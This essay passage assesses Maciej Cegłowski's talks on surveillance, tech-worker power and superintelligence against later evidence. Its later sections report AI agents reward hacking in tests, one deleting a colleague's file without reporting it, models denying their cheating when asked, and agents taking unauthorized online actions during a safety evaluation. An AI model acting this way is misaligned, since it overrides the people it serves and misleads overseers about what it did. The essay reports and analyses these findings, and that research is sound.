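The American antitrust case over Google's advertising technology would not have ended tracking either. Judge Leonie Brinkema found in 2025 that Google had broken antitrust law. The Justice Department and 17 states wanted Google to sell its ad exchange and the server that publishers use to manage their ad space (Montoya, 2026, *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*). In September 2026 Brinkema ordered changes to Google's conduct but rejected a sale as "neither realistic nor needed" (TechSpot, *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*). The European Commission had concluded that only a sale of part of the business would fix the same conduct (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*). The American and European authorities were concerned with competition, and a new owner could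 have run the same auctions with the same personal data.

The remaining two fixes have made less progress. Cegłowski wanted every connected device to have a physical switch that cuts it off from the network but leaves it working. British and EU rules for such devices cover issues such as weak passwords and security updates, but do not require a switch. He also proposed standard privacy promises that courts would enforce, modeled on the Creative Commons licenses for sharing creative work. The FTC can already punish an American company that breaks its own promises, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle such a case. Meta has argued that a federal court, not the FTC, has jurisdiction over that settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

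Cegłowski asked more generally for protection from manipulation by algorithms. Since October 2025, EU law has required political ads to be labelled with who paid for them. It allows online targeting with personal data only if people provided the data themselves and separately agreed to its use for political ads. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. Experiments have found that such ads have little effect on votes, so this probably matters less for election results than for openness. The rules do not cover unpaid posts, though the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed not based on profiling.

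### Separating friends from news on Facebook

Cegłowski thought Facebook was uniquely dangerous because it combined people's social lives with publishing. He wanted a wall between the two, like the one between a newspaper's reporters and its editorial page. He would have let Facebook keep friendships, photographs and announcements, but not news delivery or political campaigns.

No American case has sought this. The FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, in 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp and its refusal to let competing products work with its own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC’s Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms*. If the agency had won, Meta might have had to sell those apps, but Facebook could have kept its news feed. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms,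 Inc* (2025), Judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta has no monopoly because TikTok and YouTube compete with it for people's time. The FTC has appealed, arguing that he should have judged the market as it was when the agency sued, not at the time of the trial, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

The trial also showed how much Facebook had changed since the talk. Americans now spend 17 percent of their time on Facebook viewing content from friends, and 7 percent of their time on Instagram doing so. Most of what replaced that content is short videos by strangers, chosen by AI, while friends increasingly share things in private messages. Social life and publishing have partly separated without a law requiring it. Cegłowski wanted a wall between them, but one company still runs both, and its feed ranking controls even more of what people see.

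### A code of ethics

Cegłowski wanted programmers to have a professional code, as doctors and lawyers do, that would cover the use of machine learning on people. He joked that the industry's nearest equivalent was "move fast and break things". The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, had had a code for decades, and it published a new version in 2018. But programmers need no license, so those who break the code can go on working. Cegłowski also called on technology companies to pay their taxes and to give their cleaners, drivers and warehouse workers a living wage and secure jobs.

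### Why employees

Cegłowski thought companies would accept structural change only under pressure, and that only their employees could apply enough of it. Consumers couldn't boycott Google without giving up much of online life. Advertisers and publishers could win limited concessions, but they were part of the system reformers wanted to abolish. Shareholders couldn't overrule founders, who kept control however many shares other investors owned. The companies had lobbyists and lawyers to fight regulation, and the press depended on them for income. Employees had more leverage because engineers were hard to hire and slow to replace, and a small operations or security team could shut a company down by acting together.

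Cegłowski was right that advertisers have little leverage. In July 2020 more than a thousand companies stopped advertising on Facebook in a protest against hate speech, and its revenue for that quarter still rose 22 percent. But he dismissed regulation too quickly, even though he wrote that some of the changes could come only through it. Employees can make a company change a product or drop a contract, but the GDPR has done more for the first of his fixes than any staff protest.

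### Tech Solidarity and the Great Slate

In November 2016 Cegłowski founded Tech Solidarity, which organized meetings of technology workers opposed to Trump's agenda. "We want people to be afraid of the political power of their employees," he told Quartz, as quoted by the ACLU. The first meeting led to the Never Again pledge, whose signers promised not to build a registry of Muslims. More than 2,800 workers signed it, according to Digital.NYC. Cegłowski credited the pledge with getting companies to rule out such work after months of silence. These promises were easy to keep because the government did not go on to order a registry.

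Cegłowski then turned to elections. In *The Great Slate* (Idle Words, 2018), he describes asking tech workers to fund candidates for the House of Representatives in Republican-leaning districts that big donors ignored. They gave nearly $5 million. He wanted Democrats to win the House so that they could protect the 2020 census from political interference, and he wanted voters to reject white nationalism. He did not list privacy law among his aims.

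Twelve of the final thirteen candidates lost, eleven of them by a large margin. The only winner, Jared Golden of Maine, won by 139,231 votes to 136,326 after officials counted voters' second choices, according to the Maine Secretary of State's *Results of CD2 ranked-choice election now complete* (2018). Cegłowski believed that one Pennsylvania campaign knocked on more than 100,000 doors in its last week, but it still lost by 59 percent to 41, about what forecasters expected for such a district. He admits in *The Great Slate Post Mortem* (2018) that the organizing seemed to have achieved nothing electorally, though Democrats did win the House. The project also used tech workers as donors, so it did not test their power over their employers.

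### Project Maven

Google's staff provided the best evidence for that power in the same year, when they got the company to let a Pentagon contract expire without going on strike. The contract was for Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. In April 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to leave the project, and a dozen resigned, according to Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*. By June Google had told staff that it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The contract was worth only $9 million, but The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

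In February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge, citing global competition for leadership in AI, according to The Next Web. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. The Decoder reports that more than 600 employees had objected. Their letter eventually drew about a thousand signatures, a quarter as many as the Maven protest, but Google kept the deal.

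In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a former employee who had resigned over Maven gave several reasons for the difference. Google had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organizing harder, and layoffs had weakened the staff's position. Google could also point to competitors that had accepted similar terms, and to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as a warning of what might follow a refusal.

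### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about the risk that AI research, once automated, could speed up beyond human control. It had more than 1,100 signatories at first and more than 1,200 within a day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

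This is a different kind of pressure from the one Cegłowski proposed. The signers include Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and OpenAI itself supported the aim in a statement that Zvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers appealed to government, a route Cegłowski had considered unpromising. They did not threaten to stop work, nor did they ask any employer to slow down alone, since they thought competition made that too difficult. The letter shows that employees of rival companies can raise an issue together, but it is little evidence that they can force a company to do something its leaders oppose.

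### Whether engineers are still hard to replace

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, which weakens Cegłowski's premise as it applies to ordinary programming. A company that loses some of its engineers can expect the rest to do more with AI. Cegłowski had foreseen something like this, and thought time was short partly because machine learning would soon no longer need "skilled artisans" to deploy it.

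The premise holds up better for the small teams he described. People who control access to a company's live systems can still shut those systems down, and laboratories still compete for the best researchers. Bargaining power has therefore probably shifted to fewer people, many of whom own shares in their employers and have more to lose from a confrontation.

AI is not the only reason that workers have lost influence. The labor researcher Emily Mazo says the rolling layoffs began in late 2022, before AI could do much of an engineer's job (Bansal 2026, *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*). Companies have cut close to 400,000 technology jobs since 2025. Job insecurity can also push people to organize. In 2026, more than 1,600 Meta workers signed a petition against a program that recorded their computer use, including keystrokes and mouse movements, to train AI. In response,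 Meta let workers pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time.

Cegłowski wanted strikes and the use of labor law, and petitions like those at Google and Meta fall well short of that. In May 2026, Google DeepMind staff in Britain went further and voted to unionize to try to stop the military use of their work. Unions are still unusual in the private technology industry, where Mazo puts membership at just under 6 percent.

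## Present harms against fears of superintelligence

"Build a Better Monster" never discusses superintelligence, meaning an artificial intelligence far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. In two talks the year before, Cegłowski argued that the technology industry was worrying about an imaginary danger, superintelligence, while building a real one, surveillance. Evidence from 2026 weakens his reasons for calling the danger of superintelligence imaginary, but leaves his case against surveillance largely unchanged.

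### Two talks in 2016

On 26 June 2016 Cegłowski gave a ten-minute talk, *The Moral Economy of Tech* (Idle Words, 2016), to social scientists in Berkeley. The other panelists were the sociologist Kieran Healy, the Silicon Valley scholar AnnaLee Saxenian, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the best-known academics worried about advanced AI. Cegłowski said that programmers spend their careers on systems that other people designed, so they come to believe they can work out any system from first principles. He argued that machine learning then lets them avoid blame for the results. He called it "money laundering for bias", because a model trained on data from an unfair world reproduces the unfairness in mathematical form, and nobody seems to have chosen it.

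Cegłowski gave superintelligence only a few lines, describing it as a programmer's nightmare of losing control, and counted it among the industry's "fake problems". He saw the store of personal data as the real problem. He imagined the FBI demanding Facebook's records on every user born abroad to deport eleven million people, and Polish officials searching fitness trackers and card receipts for signs of pregnancy so they could investigate miscarriages. It scared him that each policy might have majority support. Healy (2016) called the remarks "excellent" in *SASE Panel on The Moral Economy of Technology*.

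Four months later, at a conference in Zagreb, Cegłowski addressed superintelligence directly. His talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016) replies to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name. As Cegłowski reconstructed Bostrom's argument, minds are physical, nothing limits intelligence to the human level, and computers can still become much faster. An AI would think at electronic speed and would want to improve itself, whatever its goals were. It could therefore redesign itself many times soon after reaching human ability. Unless its makers had already given it the right values, it might then manipulate people or use their bodies as raw material.

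Cegłowski's own argument has three premises:

1. The urgent questions about machine learning concern how people can use it to exploit other people, and who gains power from it.
2. The arguments for superintelligence are weak.
3. Belief in superintelligence does harm now, because it distracts the people who run the surveillance system and gives them a reason to collect more data.

Cegłowski concluded that people in the industry should think through the ethics of AI "as it actually exists". The claim about exploitation and power could be true even if Bostrom were entirely right about superintelligence.

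Cegłowski compared people who fear superintelligence to atomic scientists so worried about setting the atmosphere on fire that they forgot they were making a weapon. But at Los Alamos, a few physicists calculated whether the atmosphere would burn, which Cegłowski called "a legitimate concern", while the others went on building the bomb. So the same group can investigate a remote catastrophe and still attend to an obvious one.

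### The inside view and the outside view

To explain how he judged such claims, Cegłowski imagined people in robes arriving at the door to announce that a UFO is coming. A listener can take the inside view and weigh their arguments, or take the outside view and consider what kind of claim it is and who believes it. These people wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, so even a listener who cannot find the flaw in their argument has good reason to think they are a cult.

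Cegłowski thought belief in superintelligence looked like a religion from the outside, with an all-powerful being, several routes to immortality and a need for money. He also complained of "AI cosplay", meaning that believers behave like the scheming machine they fear. His main example was Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator and now runs OpenAI.

In January 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. It accepts that an idea's strangeness is some evidence against it, but holds that this evidence counts for little once a person has examined the arguments. Many people have wrongly believed they could fly, it notes, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost. The reply argues that the outside view, which means judging an idea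 by the record of similar ones, will miss every event that is the first of its kind, and that this is acceptable when a failed experiment does little harm but not when one failure could be fatal.

The outside view also depends on when someone applies it. Even in 2016 MIRI could point to prominent computer scientists who took the risk seriously, including Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, and by July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed the letter on pacing automated AI research. They know the technology well, which makes the comparison with a cult much weaker. Many of them also own shares in companies that benefit when people think AI is powerful, so someone taking the outside view still has reason to be suspicious. Settling whether the risk is real also requires examining the arguments for it.

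### More data or better algorithms

MIRI counted eleven inside-view objections in the talk. Some make their point with a joke, such as that Stephen Hawking could not talk a cat into a carrier. Others are claims about the technology that later evidence can test.

Cegłowski attributed AI's success to the huge amounts of data that engineers fed into relatively simple neural networks, "rather than radical advances in algorithms". He saw no part of such a network that an AI could keep adjusting to make itself smarter. MIRI conceded that he might be right about current systems, but answered that a problem can be worth studying now even if it is far off.

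The objection has not held up as a description of progress. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) had estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability to about a sixth each year.

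Some of the improvement comes from a second stage of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the loss does not depend on this second stage. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital. OpenAI's o3 scored 149, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5, which had done better in pretraining. The comparison between models is rough because Anthropic ran the tests under different settings.

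This also weakens the connection Cegłowski made between AI and surveillance. He thought anyone who expected AI to come from data would want microphones in every home. A model that improves by practicing mathematics or programming does not need recordings from people's homes, although companies still have commercial reasons to want them.

None of this proves that AI can improve itself without limit, since human researchers can find better algorithms too. MIRI suggested in 2017 that an AI could write a better successor instead of operating on its own mind. Part of that process now exists, since AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, though people still direct the work. Nobody outside the laboratories can say with much confidence how much this speeds up research. The evaluation group METR examined the question at Anthropic, but reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration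 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

METR has estimated that since the start of 2026 OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling four to ten times faster than it did between 2022 and 2025. Measured improvement in the models' capabilities has not sped up to match, and researchers disagree about why. Cegłowski was wrong about where progress would come from, but no one has shown that the runaway progress he doubted is under way.

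### What experiments can test

Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because it was fun to think about but "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". MIRI agreed that the lack of tests was "a huge problem". Its answer was to state ideas so precisely that other people could find the mistakes, which makes the theory more careful but does not replace experiments.

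Researchers now routinely run experiments on one part of the problem, whether a system will pursue its goal in ways its makers did not want. In a common form of this, called reward hacking, an AI finds a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. The security company Gray Swan measures how often this happens. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent was asked to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

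In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8 percent. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the British government's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five leading models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, and that most of the models denied it when asked.

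Deleting a colleague's file is far less serious than taking over the world, and these tests do not show that a system will improve itself explosively or that people could not switch it off. The large differences between models also suggest that developers can greatly reduce the behavior if they try. But Bostrom's argument depends on AI systems pursuing goals by unwanted means, which Cegłowski could treat in 2016 as a philosopher's speculation. Companies now test for this before they release a product, and they sometimes get bad results.

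### The insecure webcam

Cegłowski said that people "can't even build a secure webcam", so they had no hope of writing a moral code that would survive thousands of rounds of an AI's self-improvement. He called this the argument from Slavic pessimism. He cited Ethereum, a system for putting contracts into software, where thieves had just used a design flaw to take tens of millions of dollars.

This is a good objection to a plan for making superintelligence safe, but it does little to answer the fear of superintelligence, because a powerful machine that nobody can secure is what people fear. It reassures only those who also believe that engineers can't build a very capable AI, and progress since 2016 has made that much harder to believe.

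In the June talk, Cegłowski said that the industry had "no ability to secure large data collections over time" and concluded that society should dismantle them. He compared them to reactors that produce plutonium, which countries restrict no matter how sincerely the owner promises to behave. The same reasoning would also support being wary of building AI systems that nobody knows how to control.

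MIRI replied that nobody should try to "solve ethics" at the first attempt. Developers should instead aim for systems that do limited tasks, accept correction and have little effect on anything else. This is sensible, but engineers have not yet managed even this reliably. In August 2026, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents built on both companies' models had taken unauthorized actions online during a British safety evaluation. Such failures support Cegłowski's Slavic pessimism, but that pessimism now strengthens the case of the people he was arguing against.

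### Does fear of superintelligence distract?

Cegłowski ended the October talk by complaining that the industry had built a powerful system of social control and left it to people who were "distracted by a crazy idea". He suggested that someone who believes trillions of future lives depend on AI will conclude that poverty, war and surveillance matter little by comparison. This reasoning reminded him of communist Poland, where the promise of a better world excused everything being broken.

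MIRI thought attention to one danger of AI was more likely to draw attention to related dangers than to distract from them. It added that the long-term problems looked harder, so work on them needed to start earlier. It also asked why believing in future superintelligence should change anyone's view of how to gather data ethically. The question is fair, because a company that sells ads will want the data whatever its founders believe. But neither Cegłowski nor MIRI offered evidence about where people's attention goes.

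The disagreement has continued. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a position that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can obscure documented social and environmental harms. On the other side, Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that because of uncertainties about alignment (whether AI systems will do what people intend), "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

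The best direct test comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns. They were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophic risk increased their worry about it without reducing their worry about the harms AI was already causing.

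This is good evidence that worrying about one danger doesn't make people worry less about another, at least in the minutes after they read a headline. It doesn't measure the effect of years of exposure, and it doesn't test Cegłowski's claim, which was about the people running technology companies rather than the public. Those people have limited budgets and staff, so money spent on one problem is unavailable for another. Legislatures also have limited time, and a regulator with ten engineers has to decide what they will work on. Finding out whether fears of superintelligence divert these resources from present harms would require records of spending, hiring and lawmaking, not just surveys of the public.

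The distraction claim doesn't neatly fit what is known about company leaders. Anthropic's leaders often talk about the dangers of advanced AI, and the company also fought the Pentagon over mass surveillance. A company can therefore take both dangers seriously, though a single case cannot show that most do. The European Union also introduced its rules on targeted political advertising as governments began to discuss existential risk. Nobody has shown that it would have acted sooner or gone further without that discussion, though it might have.

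### The feed as a misaligned machine

Cegłowski's account of a feed that learns to provoke people because provocation raises engagement closely resembles the argument he rejected. People who work on AI safety would say that such a feed optimizes a proxy, because the company can't easily measure what is good for its users. It measures clicks instead, and the system keeps getting better at producing them. An agent that cheats on a Gray Swan scenario fails in the same way.

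In October 2016 Cegłowski said he did not "buy this argument at all" about Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a very intelligent system can have almost any goal, including a simple and stupid one. He thought complex minds would have complex motivations. Six months later he warned that learning algorithms can be excellent at their task and have no moral sense. The two positions are consistent only if a system acquires better motives as it becomes more intelligent, and he gave no reason to expect that. MIRI had offered an example that a critic of advertising companies should have found easy to accept: a corporation is a complicated organization, but it may have the simple goal of maximizing its own value.

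Russell used social media in the same way in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that a feed scored on clicks can succeed either by showing people what they already like or by gradually changing them so that their clicks are easier to predict. He suggested that people with extreme political views are more predictable. The idea that feeds show people what they already like fits the evidence that engagement ranking favors angry posts. The idea that feeds make people more predictable has as little experimental support as Cegłowski's claim about the political fringes.

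The two men still disagree about what has gone wrong. Russell blames the practice of giving a machine a fixed objective and then making it very good at pursuing it. His remedy is to build machines that remain uncertain about what people want and therefore let people correct them. Cegłowski is concerned with who owns the machine and what they gain from it. A social media company can correct its feed whenever it likes. If the feed serves users badly but the company leaves it alone because anger is profitable, better engineering will not change that decision.

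A fully obedient AI would therefore remove much of Russell's worry but might make Cegłowski's worse. In Cegłowski's story about deportation, the software does exactly what an elected government asks. Legal limits on stored data would make the deportations harder, but would do little to stop an AI that had escaped its developers' control.
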